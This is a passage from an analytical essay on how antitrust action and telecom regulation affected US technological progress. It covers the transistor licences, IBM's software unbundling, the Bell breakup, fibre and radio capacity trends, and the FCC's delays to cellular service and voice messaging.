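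*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) compared 72 transistor patents with matched controls and found that licensing raised citations by about 130%. Citations did not rise further when the decree ended the royalties in 1956, so access and training apparently mattered much more than price.

AT&T licensed the transistor voluntarily, but the pending 1949 antitrust suit probably influenced the decision. Commentators at the time thought the company wanted to appease the government, and Gordon Moore later called the suit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry. Bell's engineers also hoped to learn from other companies' improvements. If the suit did prompt the licences, the threat of a breakup helped computing more than the settlement that ended the suit.

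Nagler and colleagues acknowledge that no control patent really resembles the transistor. They also cannot tell whether licensing led to additional inventions or only made the same inventions appear sooner. If it only made them appear sooner, it did not change the long-run rate of improvement.

### IBM and the sale of software

In 1952, the government sued IBM, accusing it of monopolizing punched cards and the tabulating machines that processed the data stored on them. A 1956 decree settled the suit. IBM had only rented its machines to customers. Wiener reports that IBM agreed to sell them too, at prices that were reasonable in relation to the rent, and to let others buy parts for repairs and upgrades. Independent companies then began to trade and lease IBM equipment. IBM also had to license its patents. Some of these conditions lasted four decades, until a court phased out the last of them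 in a 1997 order, reported in Trade Regulation Reporter's *United States v. International Business Machines Corp*.

The decree left IBM free to include software in the price of its computers. By the mid-1960s, independent companies were offering programs for large computers, but manufacturers undercut them by giving software away, according to the Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product*. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued IBM for monopolizing general-purpose computers, partly through this bundling. It asked the court to make IBM price hardware, software and support separately, and reserved the right to seek a breakup. Later that year, IBM began to charge separately for much of its software and services.

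In *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, the legal scholar Tim Wu argues that the government's antitrust suit pushed IBM to unbundle its software from its hardware, which made room for an independent software industry. Watts Humphrey, who ran IBM's programming in the late 1960s, supports this account in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10*. He recalls that a corporate committee was studying software prices before the government sued, and that IBM's lawyers were already warning that tying one product to another would be illegal if a court judged the company a monopoly. IBM also faced pressure from private suits, filed by the rival computer maker Control Data in 1968 and the software company Applied Data Research in 1969.

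*The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (Stapp 2020) argues that IBM would probably have unbundled anyway, because computer companies have repeatedly combined products and separated them again. Its examples include the personal computer, whose parts came from many suppliers, and Google's Android phones, which followed Apple's more integrated iPhone. IBM also had a commercial motive, since it could charge for what it had been giving away. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985), two IBM veterans discussed unbundling as a business opportunity. These points make it likely that IBM would have unbundled eventually, but they don't explain why it did so in 1969. Legal pressure most plausibly determined the timing, and without it the software industry would probably have grown up somewhat later.

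The lawsuit went on for another twelve years. The trial began only in 1975, and the government's side alone filled 104,000 pages of transcript. In January 1982, the Justice Department dropped the case as "without merit". Scherer reviews seven famous monopoly cases, including this one, in *Technological Innovation and Monopolization* and concludes that courts can weigh innovation against monopoly but have usually taken far too long.

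The long trial may have made IBM a weaker competitor. Wu quotes a reporter who described lawyers deciding what people could say at meetings and developers who were not allowed to buy a rival's machine. Stapp quotes another law professor, Richard Epstein, who argues that IBM raised prices to reduce its market share, which improved its legal position, and cut them only after the suit ended. That would help explain why computing costs, as measured by Nordhaus, fell slowly in 1975–85 and fast in the next decade. IBM's share did fall, from about 50% in 1969 to 37% in 1982, but it could also have fallen because rivals brought out new kinds of computer. In 1970, an IBM mainframe with 112 kilobytes of memory cost about $700,000. The company's first personal computer, in 1981, had a seventh of the memory and cost about $1,500. IBM's pricing policy could hardly have caused a difference that large.

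Wu also credits the suit with IBM's restraint in personal computers. IBM did not demand exclusive rights to Microsoft's operating system or try to take over the company, and other manufacturers were soon selling compatible machines. However, Bill Gates said in 1994 that Microsoft had insisted on keeping the right to license the system to others, and had accepted a low fixed fee from IBM in return. Crandall and Jackson give most of the credit to the microprocessor, which was invented two years after the suit began. Wu could still be partly right, because the microprocessor made small computers possible but doesn't explain why IBM failed to control the market for them. The evidence that fear of the government held IBM back is circumstantial, though, and Gates's account is a simpler explanation.

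A government victory might have done more harm than the trial did. The Justice Department had asked the court to bar IBM from introducing hardware unlikely to earn returns comparable to those on its other products. Crandall and Jackson argue that this rule could have kept IBM from competing with new products such as personal computers. The department drafted the rule in 1969, when nobody could have known what it would prevent.

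### The breakup of the Bell System

The government's 1974 suit against AT&T repeated many of the charges in its 1949 suit, and this time it led to a breakup. On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies. They had to give all long-distance carriers equal access to their networks and could buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

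Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared technical fields where Bell had regularly patented with related fields where it had not. The two groups followed the same trend until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison fields would imply (95% confidence interval: 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Companies with earlier patents accounted for 63% of the increase, so it came largely from existing firms that could now reach customers.

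This result supports the explanation for the missing effect in 1956. Free patents did little to increase invention in telephone equipment while the Bell System controlled the buyers, and invention increased once the government separated the buyers from the manufacturer. But a breakup may not have been the only way to achieve that. Crandall and Jackson note that competition in long-distance calls developed faster in Canada after 1993, although the government did not break up the telephone companies there.

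Many people feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Labs, and on the day it took effect the *New York Times* warned that the laboratory's funds might shrink and its research turn toward short-term products. To test this, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell's successors with an artificial Bell System, built from other companies whose patenting had followed a similar path: 49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric. The successors filed 107 fewer patents a year than this comparison predicted, a drop of 24%, but about 16 more that ranked in the top tenth of their field by citations, an increase of 37% over the laboratory's earlier average.

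The estimated drop may be too large. The government dropped its suit against IBM on the same day that it announced the AT&T settlement, so if IBM began to patent more freely afterwards, the artificial Bell System's patenting grew too fast. The data also end in 1990, which is too early to confirm the reassuring finding about important patents, because a laboratory that gives up long-term research can live off earlier work for years. Citations are a poor guide to whether a laboratory will produce another invention as important as the transistor, because such inventions are too rare for statistics to capture. The study does show that the breakup did not destroy Bell Labs in the first few years afterwards, and that other companies' gains far outweighed its lost patents. But Watzinger and Schnitzer also co-wrote the studies of the 1956 decree and the transistor licences, so the statistical case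 for all three effects depends on closely related methods and has little independent support so far.

### Antitrust as a test of Kurzweil's claim

The 1956 decree had no visible effect on Nordhaus's cost series, although the patent evidence suggests that it increased invention in computing. The increase was far too small to show in such a series, and a law that reduced invention by a similar amount would have been just as hard to see on Kurzweil's curves.

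These cases are a poor guide to the effects of stricter regulation. Under an antitrust decree, a dominant company has to share its technology or stay out of certain businesses, while its competitors remain free to design and sell what they like. A safety rule would usually apply to those competitors too, and the small companies that benefited most from Bell's patents could least afford a long licensing process.

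## How fast did telephone and radio technology improve under regulation?

For most of the twentieth century, American telephony was under much closer economic regulation than computing. If such regulation slows technical progress, the effect should be visible in how fast telephone cables improved. Radio is a second test case, because transmitting on most frequencies requires a government's permission.

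### A protected monopoly

Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent companies then began to offer telephone service. AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust suit, it promised to connect the independents and to stop buying competitors without the government's approval. Meanwhile, states set up commissions to control local rates. Most officials came to see telephony as a natural monopoly, a service that one company can provide more cheaply than several. Congress gave a railway regulator authority over interstate calls in 1910 and transferred it in 1934 to the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also licensed radio transmitters.

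The commissions used rate-of-return regulation. In its simplest form, a company's permitted yearly revenue was

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (*r* × *B*)

where *B*, the rate base, is the value of the equipment still on the company's books and *r* is the approved rate of return. With a rate base of $10 billion and a return of 8%, the company could earn $800 million. If it installed another $1 billion of equipment, it could earn $80 million more. If it could raise that money at 6%, its shareholders gained $20 million a year. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that such a company has a reason to use more capital than the cheapest method requires. That could speed up an industry whose progress depends on expensive cables and exchanges.

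The same formula weakened the pressure to replace old equipment. Commissions kept prices down by spreading the cost of equipment over long lives. If an exchange cost $100 million and the commission allowed 40 years to write it off, $50 million would still be on the books after 20 years. If the company then replaced the exchange with a better one, either customers would keep paying for the scrapped exchange or shareholders would lose $50 million. In a competitive market, a rival with better equipment would force the company to take that loss, but a monopoly could delay the replacement.

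Rose (2014), in *Learning from the Past*, reviews research on price and entry regulation across many industries. Economists found that it raised costs, weakened the incentive to operate efficiently and often held back innovation. The closest case to telephony in her review is cable television. Between 1984 and 1996, Congress deregulated cable prices, regulated them again and then deregulated them a second time. Regulation usually lowered prices but also seems to have reduced quality and investment.

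Regulated telephone bills also paid for Bell Labs. The local Bell companies gave AT&T a share of their revenue for research and other central services, while Western Electric paid for product development and recovered the money through its equipment prices. Regulators generally allowed both costs to be included in telephone rates, so every subscriber in effect paid a small research tax. Because AT&T expected to own the network for decades, it could also wait for basic research to produce useful results. This support for research is the best argument that regulation helped, though the money depended on AT&T's monopoly at least as much as on price control.

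When the FCC replaced AT&T's rate-of-return regulation with a cap on prices in 1989, it estimated that telephone productivity had historically grown about 2.5 percentage points a year faster than productivity in the wider economy. At that pace, the industry's productivity relative to the wider economy doubles in 28 years. Transmission improved far faster, but it was only part of a telephone company's costs, which also included poles, vans, buildings and repair crews. Long-distance prices are a poor guide to the cost of transmission because regulators kept them high to subsidize local service.

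### From copper wire to glass fibre

Nineteenth-century telegraph lines carried a few bits per second. In 1940, AT&T opened a line that could carry 300 calls at once over coaxial cable, in which a metal tube surrounds the central wire. Microwave radio relays followed in 1948. The best coaxial system, installed in 1975, carried 274 megabits per second, enough for about 4,000 calls, but needed a repeater every kilometre to restore the signal.

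The first commercial optical fibres, in 1980, carried only 45 megabits per second, but the light could travel ten kilometres between repeaters. Engineers compare such systems by multiplying speed by distance, and on that measure the new fibre was only 1.6 times as good as the best coaxial cable. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) puts the gain at no more than about a factor of two. That was some six years of progress at the pace of the coaxial era, about 11% a year. (AI Impacts warns that the page contains uncorrected errors, which it thinks are unlikely to affect its main conclusion that there was no sudden leap.)

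Fibre mattered because it had so much more room to improve. From 1975 to 2000, the product of transmission speed and distance in laboratory experiments doubled every year. Much of this progress began outside the American telephone monopoly. Charles Kao, working for a British laboratory, had argued in 1966 that purer glass could carry telephone signals. In 1970, the glassmaker Corning made a fibre that let 1% of the light through after one kilometre. By 1979, a Japanese group had made one that let through the same share after 100 kilometres. Bell Labs also contributed, as one of two groups that built a semiconductor laser in 1970 that ran continuously at room temperature.

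The engineers Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee compiled a longer series of the highest speeds on undersea cables and internet backbones. Amaya (2008) reports in *A Functional Approach for Studying Technological Progress* that they found growth of 18.9% a year since the series began in the nineteenth century, and 34.7% a year since 1940. At the second rate, speeds double about every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law. But that rate probably averages slow decades of coaxial cable with much faster decades of fibre. AI Impacts finds that one smoothly accelerating curve fits the speed-and-distance data well, while the chart it took the data from shows two straight lines that meet in about 1977. The computing data allow a similar choice of readings.

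### Cooper's law

Martin Cooper, who led the Motorola team that built the first handheld cellular phone, claims an equally long trend for radio. According to Mobility TechZone's *Cooper's Law of Spectral Efficiency* (2015), the number of conversations that all the useful radio spectrum can carry over a given area doubles every 30 months, or grows 28% a year. Cooper traces this growth back to Guglielmo Marconi's first transmissions in 1895.

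Cooper explained his calculation in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Martin Cooper* (2008). He started with Marconi's transatlantic signal, which spread over every frequency then in reach and covered so much of the globe that the Earth could have held perhaps two or three such conversations at once. He then estimated how many conversations the best technology at several later dates could have fitted onto the Earth. He found a million-fold gain in the first 50 years and another in the next 50. A million-fold gain is 20 doublings, so capacity doubled every two and a half years on average. He also found that the cost of sending a bit by radio had halved every three and a half years.

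Cooper's count combines progress in opening up new frequencies, packing more information into each frequency, and using the same frequency in several places at once. IEEE Spectrum's *The End of Spectrum Scarcity* reports that the US government's tables of permitted frequency uses stopped at 60 megahertz in the 1920s and now reach 300,000 megahertz. If all frequencies were equally useful, which they are not, that 5,000-fold increase would account for 12 of Cooper's 40 doublings. Cellular networks increased reuse by dividing a city into small cells with weak transmitters, so callers a few cells apart can share a frequency.

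Amaya's MIT thesis measures only the second kind of progress, spectral efficiency, which is the number of bits per second that a system sends through each hertz of radio bandwidth. Amaya found that the peak spectral efficiency of the leading systems had grown by about 15% a year since 1901, doubling every four and a half years. That is about 22 doublings in a century, compared with Cooper's 40. The two results are compatible because Cooper also counts new frequencies and reuse.

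Even 15% is probably too high, because Amaya changed how he measured mobile telephones. For those up to 1962, he counted the words spoken, at 13 bits a word, but for later ones he used the data rate of the channel. He therefore rates the American mobile telephone system of 1962 at 70 bits per second and the first American cellular system, of 1983, at 9,600, although both carried each conversation on a 30-kilohertz channel. This change of method creates an apparent 137-fold gain, or about seven of the 22 doublings.

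Cooper also had a commercial interest in his law. He co-founded ArrayComm, which developed "smart" antennas that aim a signal at one user instead of broadcasting it in all directions, and he promoted them as the way to continue the trend. In a speech covered in RCR Wireless' *ArrayComm leader says industry still lacks maturity*, he admitted that his advice to invest in them was "self-serving". According to Gregson's *Spectral efficiency can be improved* (2000), he expected gains "by the trillions" over the next 50 years, although his law implies only another million-fold gain. The think tank ITIF (2012) complained that ArrayComm had yet to deliver on its promise and seemed to earn most of its money from patents and software. Cooper was right about the direction of the technology, since systems with many antennas later became standard in mobile networks and Wi-Fi.

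By Cooper's account, regulation sometimes sped up the trend. He says most of its bumps came when companies were short of spectrum or when the government demanded new technology before it would release more. He and his colleagues at Motorola could not get enough frequencies, so they cut the width of a radio channel from about 100 kilohertz to 25. A rise in spectral efficiency is therefore poor evidence that regulation did no harm, since engineers may fit more calls into the same spectrum because the regulator will not give them more.

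Peak wireless speed grew less steadily. It rose by 5% a year from 1895 to 1979 and by 51% a year from 1979 to 2009, though only five systems represent the first 84 years. In *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport*, Amaya and Magee (2008) attribute the change to cellular networks and see no further change in the growth rate with later generations of mobile standards. The first three cellular systems in the data are Japanese (1979), Nordic (1981) and American (1983). Like Kurzweil's chart of the best computers, this trend tracks only the world's best systems, so it cannot show how long American regulators delayed cellular service.

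### What customers could buy

Most of these figures describe the best laboratory equipment or a standard's peak speed, and customers got less. In 2000, Cooper said that digital mobile networks were supposed to have 10 to 40 times the capacity of the old ones but had delivered 2.6 times. At the pace of his law, a 2.6-fold gain should take less than three and a half years. He also warned that the next generation, advertised at two megabits per second, would deliver 1.1 in practice, shared among everyone using the channel.

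Advances in optical fibre took longer to get from the laboratory to the market after 2000. During the 1990s, engineers learned to send many wavelengths of light down one fibre, each carrying its own stream of data. Three research groups passed one terabit (a trillion bits) per second in 1996, and companies were selling systems with that capacity about five years later. A laboratory reached 11 terabits per second in 2001, but commercial systems did not come close until about 2010.

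No regulator had to approve the new equipment. The telecommunications market had collapsed, and according to *Scaling Optical Communications for the Next Decade and Beyond*, each system installed early in the decade could carry about as much as all the traffic on the network, so interest in better systems faded. AI Impacts found the same pattern in transatlantic cables, whose capacity surged between 1996 and 2001 and then stagnated for about 15 years. It suspects that companies overbuilt during the internet boom.

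### Slower growth since 2000

Demand recovered, but growth in fibre capacity did not return to its old pace. The Japanese research institute NICT holds the latest record for ordinary fibre, which has a single light-carrying core. Its *World Record* (2026) reports that NICT and its partners sent 450 terabits per second through fibre already installed in London. That is 41 times the 2001 record, or growth of 15% a year, whereas capacity doubled about every eight months in the early 1990s.

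The main reason is a limit that Claude Shannon derived at Bell Labs in 1948. The capacity *C* of a channel, in bits per second, is at most

*C* = *W* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *W* is its bandwidth and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Doubling the bandwidth doubles the capacity. Doubling the capacity by strengthening the signal is much harder, because a signal 100 times as strong as the noise has to become 10,000 times as strong. In glass, very strong light also distorts itself, so beyond a certain power the capacity falls. Peter Winzer of Bell Labs, writing in Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling Optical Fiber Networks* (2015), argued that this ruled out 75 terabits per second over 1,000 kilometres in the band that most systems use. The products on sale in 2013 already carried nearly 20.

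Recent records have therefore come mostly from using more bandwidth. A 2011 experiment carried 64 terabits per second in 8 terahertz of bandwidth, and the London team used 42.4 terahertz. Bandwidth grew more than fivefold, while bits per second per hertz rose only from 8 to 10.6. Extra bandwidth costs money because each new band needs a different kind of amplifier. Brian Smith of the component maker Lumentum says in Gazettabyte's *How scaling optical networks is soon to change* that slower progress in chips is also making faster transmitters harder to build. Lumentum sells equipment for the alternatives, but Winzer had made the argument from Shannon's limit years earlier.

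Researchers can still multiply capacity by putting several cores into one fibre. NICT's *World Record Achieved in Transmission Capacity and Distance* (2025) describes 1.02 petabits (1,020 terabits) per second over 1,808 kilometres, through 19 cores. TechSpot's *Researchers set a real-time fiber record* (2026) reports that a Chinese team reached 3.2 petabits per second in real time in October 2026, though over only 10.3 kilometres. But operators would have to lay new cable to benefit, and Winzer doubted they would without an advantage as great as fibre once had over copper.

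Growth in peak wireless speeds has also slowed. The fastest Wi-Fi standard in Amaya's data, from 2009, reached 600 megabits per second. Wi-Fi 7, which came to market in 2024, reaches about 46 gigabits per second at the highest speed its specification allows. That is growth of 29% a year, down from 51%. Spectral efficiency has stayed closer to its earlier trend. Amaya and Magee projected 30 bits per second per hertz for 2015, and 5G mobile networks, which are officially required to support that figure at peak, opened in 2019. Amaya had expected growth to slow first in coverage density, the data rate available per square metre, because cells only a few metres wide can hardly shrink further and still be useful.

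### The legal changes of 1934, 1984 and 1996

The table gives the growth rates in the same units. The rates for commercial fibre, record fibre and Wi-Fi are based on only the first and last years of data, so they are rougher than the fitted trends.

| Measure | Period | Growth, % a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired speed (Koh and Magee) | since 1940 | 35 | 2.0 years |
| Commercial capacity of one fibre | 1980–2000 | 47 | 1.5 years |
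| Commercial capacity of one fibre | 2000–13 | 28 | 2.5 years |
| Record for single-core fibre | 2001–26 | 15 | 4.7 years |
| Peak wireless speed (Amaya) | 1895–1979 | 5 | 13 years |
| Peak wireless speed (Amaya) | 1979–2009 | 51 | 1.4 years |
| Peak Wi-Fi speed | 2009–24 | 29 | 2.4 years |
| Spectral efficiency (Amaya) | 1901–2009 | 15 | 4.5 years |
| Cooper's law | since 1895 | 28 | 2.5 years |

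The effect of the 1934 act is impossible to measure with these data. The radio series has no entries between 1901 and 1946. Wired speeds grew faster after 1940 than before, so federal regulation did not stop that growth. But coaxial cable arrived at the same time and could hide a smaller effect.

The two big accelerations began before the Bell System's breakup in 1984. AT&T sent test signals through fibre under Chicago in 1977, and Britain's Post Office, a state monopoly, was carrying live calls by fibre soon afterwards. Cellular service started in 1979. The commercial capacity of a fibre grew by about 52% a year between 1980 and 1987, a period that includes the breakup, and by 48% a year between 1987 and 1995. Competition may well have made companies install fibre sooner, but a record of the best available equipment cannot show whether it did.

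The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition and made the established companies lease parts of their networks to rivals. By then, fibre capacity had been surging for four years. The Act dealt with local networks and had little to do with the boom in Atlantic undersea cables, which coincided with both the Act and the rush of investment in internet companies. The later slowdown in fibre fits the market collapse and Shannon's limit better than it fits any change in the law.

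Regulation is a more likely cause of delay on the last stretch of wire to the customer. *Growth in the “New Economy”*, a study of American bandwidth in the 1990s, reports that the best system due for shipment in 2000 could send 560 gigabits per second down one fibre, about ten million times the speed of a household's dial-up modem. The consultancy Entropy Economics argues that the FCC and the state commissions extended price controls and complex rules to local broadband until investment stopped, and so helped to cause the crash. Regulation cannot fully explain the crash, because long-distance carriers, which had far more freedom, had built much more capacity than they could sell. The cost of digging up streets to reach every house, which is high under any law, also helps explain why home connections were slow.

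## Which telephone services did regulation delay, and at what cost?

The best cables and radios kept improving through decades of regulation, but Americans could not always buy what engineers had already built. The cellular telephone is the best-documented case of delay. AT&T gave the FCC a full design in 1971, but commercial service did not begin until 1983.

### Twelve years of indecision

From 1946, AT&T offered telephone service to cars through one powerful transmitter per city, so each call used up a channel across the whole area. Joel Engel, who worked on the early cellular designs at Bell Labs, recalls in *The Early History of Cellular Telephone* that the main frequency band could carry only three calls at once in Manhattan. Davis writes in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* that reusing channels in small cells promised a thousandfold increase in the service's availability.

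A cellular system needed a wide band of frequencies, and the FCC had given the most suitable ones to television. According to *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the agency turned down a request from AT&T in 1947. In 1952 it planned for 2,002 television stations, but only 603 were broadcasting ten years later. In July 1968, it opened an inquiry into moving some of the little-used television channels to mobile radio.

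The FCC then took more than a decade to decide who should hold the licences. In 1970 it set aside 64 megahertz for cellular service. In 1974 it cut this to 40 megahertz and reserved it for telephone companies, with one system per city. A year later it opened each city's single licence to any qualified carrier. Small radio companies sued, arguing that AT&T would still win everywhere. They lost in 1976, but the court warned that competing applications would cause long hearings in almost every large city. In April 1981, as RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses* recounts, the FCC settled on two systems per city, one run by a telephone company and one by an outsider. Service opened in Chicago in October 1983.

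Companies protecting their own interests caused much of the delay. Broadcasters fought to keep their empty channels. Motorola, the main supplier of private two-way radios for taxis and delivery fleets, wanted the frequencies for those customers. AT&T argued for a monopoly but had little idea how large the market would become. Around 1980, its consultants at McKinsey predicted that the United States would have 900,000 cellular telephones by 2000, but the actual number was over 109 million.

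### When was the technology ready?

Estimates of the delay range from seven years to four decades. Reason counts from the 1940s, when the components did not exist. Engel recalls that even around 1970 his colleagues doubted the system was feasible. A cellular telephone had to tune to any of 800 channels, while existing mobile radios needed a separate heated crystal for each channel. The electronic circuits that could replace the crystals were still in the laboratory, as were the first microprocessors.

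At the other end of the range, MIT economist Jerry Hausman puts the delay at seven to ten years in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997), assuming that the technology was ready in the early 1970s. A 1991 study by the consultancy National Economic Research Associates likewise concluded that systems could have been running in 1973 if the FCC had gone straight from its 1970 decision to licensing. That schedule would have left barely two years between AT&T's design and a working service.

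Japan started cellular service in 1979 and the Nordic countries in 1981, and Engel says both used the design AT&T had published. These dates are only a rough check on the American delay, because those countries' telephone systems were state-run and may have had delays of their own.

The best evidence is AT&T's trial system in Chicago, which began operating in January 1979 and eventually served 2,000 customers. Davis reports that it worked very well. The FCC had taken 20 months to approve the trial, so it could have started sooner. Commercial service began almost five years after the trial did, and if the FCC had approved the trial faster, that gap would probably have been more than six years. The delay could have been ten years only if manufacturers could have built the equipment in 1973, which Engel's account makes doubtful.

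### Putting a price on the wait

Hausman measured the cost of the delay as the consumer surplus Americans lost, which is the value they would have got from the service beyond what they would have paid for it. His method, which goes back to the economist John Hicks, treats a product that isn't yet on sale as if its price were so high that nobody would buy it. Hausman calls this the virtual price. When the product arrives, buyers gain as if its price had fallen from the virtual price to the actual one.

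If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the gain is the area of a triangle:

consumer surplus = ½ × *Q* × (*p*\* − *p*)

where *Q* is the quantity sold, *p* the actual price and *p*\* the virtual price. To find *p*\*, Hausman needed the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. He estimated it from prices and subscriber numbers in the 30 largest metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993. High demand in a city can itself push up the price there, so he used prices in other cities, along with taxes and construction costs, to isolate price differences that had other causes. The elasticity was 0.51, so a 10% price rise would lose about 5% of subscribers.

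If the demand curve is a straight line, the gap between the actual price and the price at which demand falls to zero equals the actual price divided by the elasticity, so consumer surplus equals total spending divided by twice the elasticity. Americans were spending about $24 billion a year on cellular service, which gives a surplus of about the same amount. Hausman treats this as a lower bound. He got $49.8 billion, with a standard error of $22.6 billion, using a demand curve with the same elasticity at every price. Demand on that curve never reaches zero and the full area under it is infinite, so he counted only the gain since 1985, when his industry data began.

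Hausman also raised the lower bound to $31 billion, apparently by mistake. He reasoned that a virtual price of $97 a month was too low, since service in New York already cost $125. But with an average bill of $49 and an elasticity of 0.51, the virtual price is about $145, so it needs no correction. The $97 is roughly the gap between the virtual price and the actual price.

Hausman estimated the loss from the delay as what Americans would have gained in 1983 if cellular service had already existed for ten years. The table shows his results in 1994 dollars and similar estimates for voice messaging, the telephone companies' answering service.

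| Service and year | Assumptions | Loss in that year |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular, 1983 | Price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Cellular, 1983 | Price 50% higher | $33.5 billion |
| Cellular, 1983 | Price 50% higher, demand half as great | $16.7 billion |
| Voice messaging, 1988 | Price and demand as in 1994 | $1.27 billion |
| Voice messaging, 1988 | Price 50% higher | $1.0–1.1 billion |

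He put the total cost of the cellular delay at close to $100 billion. Ellig (2006) later reported in *Costs and Consequences of Federal Telecommunications Regulations* that the delay had cost consumers $50 billion a year. That figure is too high because it applies the value of a mature service to every year of waiting.

Hausman's higher figures are based on too many subscribers. The $24 billion lower bound uses about 42 million, the number at the end of 1996, thirteen years after launch. He reports that subscriptions had been growing by 25% to 35% a year, which implies only about 20 million ten years after launch. The case with halved demand is therefore the most realistic of the three for 1983. American cellular service did not reach one million subscribers until 1987, so losses in the first years of the delay would have been much smaller.

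### Would early service have been as good or as cheap?

Gregory Rosston, then deputy chief economist at the FCC, commented on Hausman's paper when it was published. He argued that a 50% price increase was far too small to represent an earlier launch. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, and the price of telephone exchange equipment had also dropped steeply as microprocessors improved. Even fewer people could have afforded cellular service in the 1970s. Hausman's case with halved demand partly answers this objection because it allows for cruder early telephones, but he did not model handsets costing thousands of dollars.

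Rosston also pointed out that the FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have created a monopoly in each city, so the delay gave Americans competition. But competition meant splitting the frequencies between two companies. AT&T, which wanted the monopoly, estimated that the smaller allocation raised the investment per user from about $650 to $1,600, not counting the telephone. The benefit of competition was probably modest at first. In *The Evolution of Markets Under Entry and Standards Regulation*, a study of 140 countries, Gruber and Verboven (2001) found that competition sped up the adoption of early analogue systems much less than that of later digital ones, perhaps because analogue networks had so little spare capacity. Competition is therefore unlikely to have made up for the years Americans waited.

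Pakes thought the losses were large enough to justify "a hard look" at the FCC, and he accepted the lower bounds as roughly right. He relied on the implied virtual prices, which seemed reasonable to him, rather than on the statistics. Any such estimate depends on how people would behave at prices nobody has observed, and Hausman's model did not include the prices of ordinary telephone calls or the older car telephones. Pakes also noted that Hausman had not weighed any benefits of delay.

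Hausman replied to a few of these points in footnotes. He argued that his statistical method should remove the error caused by using an average bill to measure price, and that the low elasticity was reasonable because cellular customers had few substitutes. Neither reply establishes what a cellular telephone would have cost in 1975. The delay very probably cost Americans tens of billions of dollars in total, but the evidence does not support a loss of $50 billion a year.

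### Did late starters catch up?

If the FCC only delayed cellular service, American use should have grown at a normal pace once service began. Gruber and Verboven tested this pattern across countries with data for 1981–97. They assumed that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the market fills up. They estimated how far along the curve each country was and how quickly it was moving.

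Service spread faster in countries that issued licences late, but not fast enough for them to catch up soon. In the researchers' preferred comparison, two countries that started at different dates but were otherwise alike would converge around 2002. In simpler versions of the model, they would converge between 2014 and 2019. These dates are projections from data that end in 1997. Even so, the gap would have widened if service had spread more slowly in the late countries.

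The technology shows no lasting damage either, since peak wireless speeds worldwide grew much faster after 1979 than before. *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies* (Hazlett and Muñoz, 2009) reports that American consumers gained at least $150 billion a year from wireless service by the late 2000s. Pakes suggested that a delay could slow later progress, because inventors who see a finished product held up for years may stop working on the next one. Nobody has measured that effect here, and the rapid progress after 1983 suggests it was small.

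American manufacturers suffered a more lasting loss. In 1974, the FCC barred AT&T from making mobile telephones, so the company had to share its technology with Motorola and Japanese firms to make sure there would be phones for its system. When the FCC lifted the ban in 1981, AT&T was too far behind and soon gave up.

### Voice messaging

In 1981, AT&T asked the FCC for permission to build voice messaging into its telephone exchanges. The FCC would allow this only if AT&T kept the service separate, because it feared that the company would use revenue from telephone bills to subsidize messaging. AT&T said a redesign would take three years. The antitrust settlement that broke up the Bell System then barred the local Bell companies from offering information services. A court relaxed this ban in 1988, and the companies introduced voice messaging in 1990, five to seven years late by Hausman's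 estimate.

Hausman applied the same method to data from 18 states and found that consumers gained $1.27 billion a year by 1994. The estimate fell to about $480 million if he assumed a straight-line demand curve. He estimated that the subsidies the FCC feared would have cost consumers less than $100,000. Pakes objected that the model did not properly account for answering machines, but thought the result was, if anything, too low.

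Rosston defended the FCC by suggesting that it may have withheld permission for voice messaging to make the Bell companies open their networks to competitors, which could have been worth more than the service itself. Hausman answered that consumers bore the losses from this bargaining. Rosston did not show that the FCC had made such a calculation, and by Hausman's account it never compared the costs and benefits. The delay was not very harmful, since customers could buy answering machines in the meantime. Once the service was legal, it grew to 16 million subscribers by 1996.

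### Plugging in other companies' equipment

AT&T also controlled what its customers could attach to a telephone line. Its tariff, the terms of service it filed with the FCC, prohibited any device that the telephone company had not supplied. The rule even covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not overhear. AT&T argued that the cup distorted speech and so harmed the person at the other end. The FCC held hearings in 1950 and eventually ruled for AT&T. An appeals court overturned this decision, reasoning that a caller could get the same effect with cupped hands, according to the website History of Computer Communications. The 1956 ruling protected any use of a telephone that was "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

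The FCC told AT&T to cancel its rules against harmless devices, but then let the company file a new tariff that still banned most connections. This tariff blocked the Carterfone, a cradle that linked an ordinary telephone to a two-way radio. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, while telephone companies threatened his customers with penalties. The FCC struck down the tariff in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) and held that it had been unlawful from the start.

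The FCC stressed in the same decision that AT&T had written the ban and that the agency had never ordered it. So the ban was partly a monopolist's own policy. But customers could not switch to another telephone company, and the FCC had let the ban stand for more than a decade.

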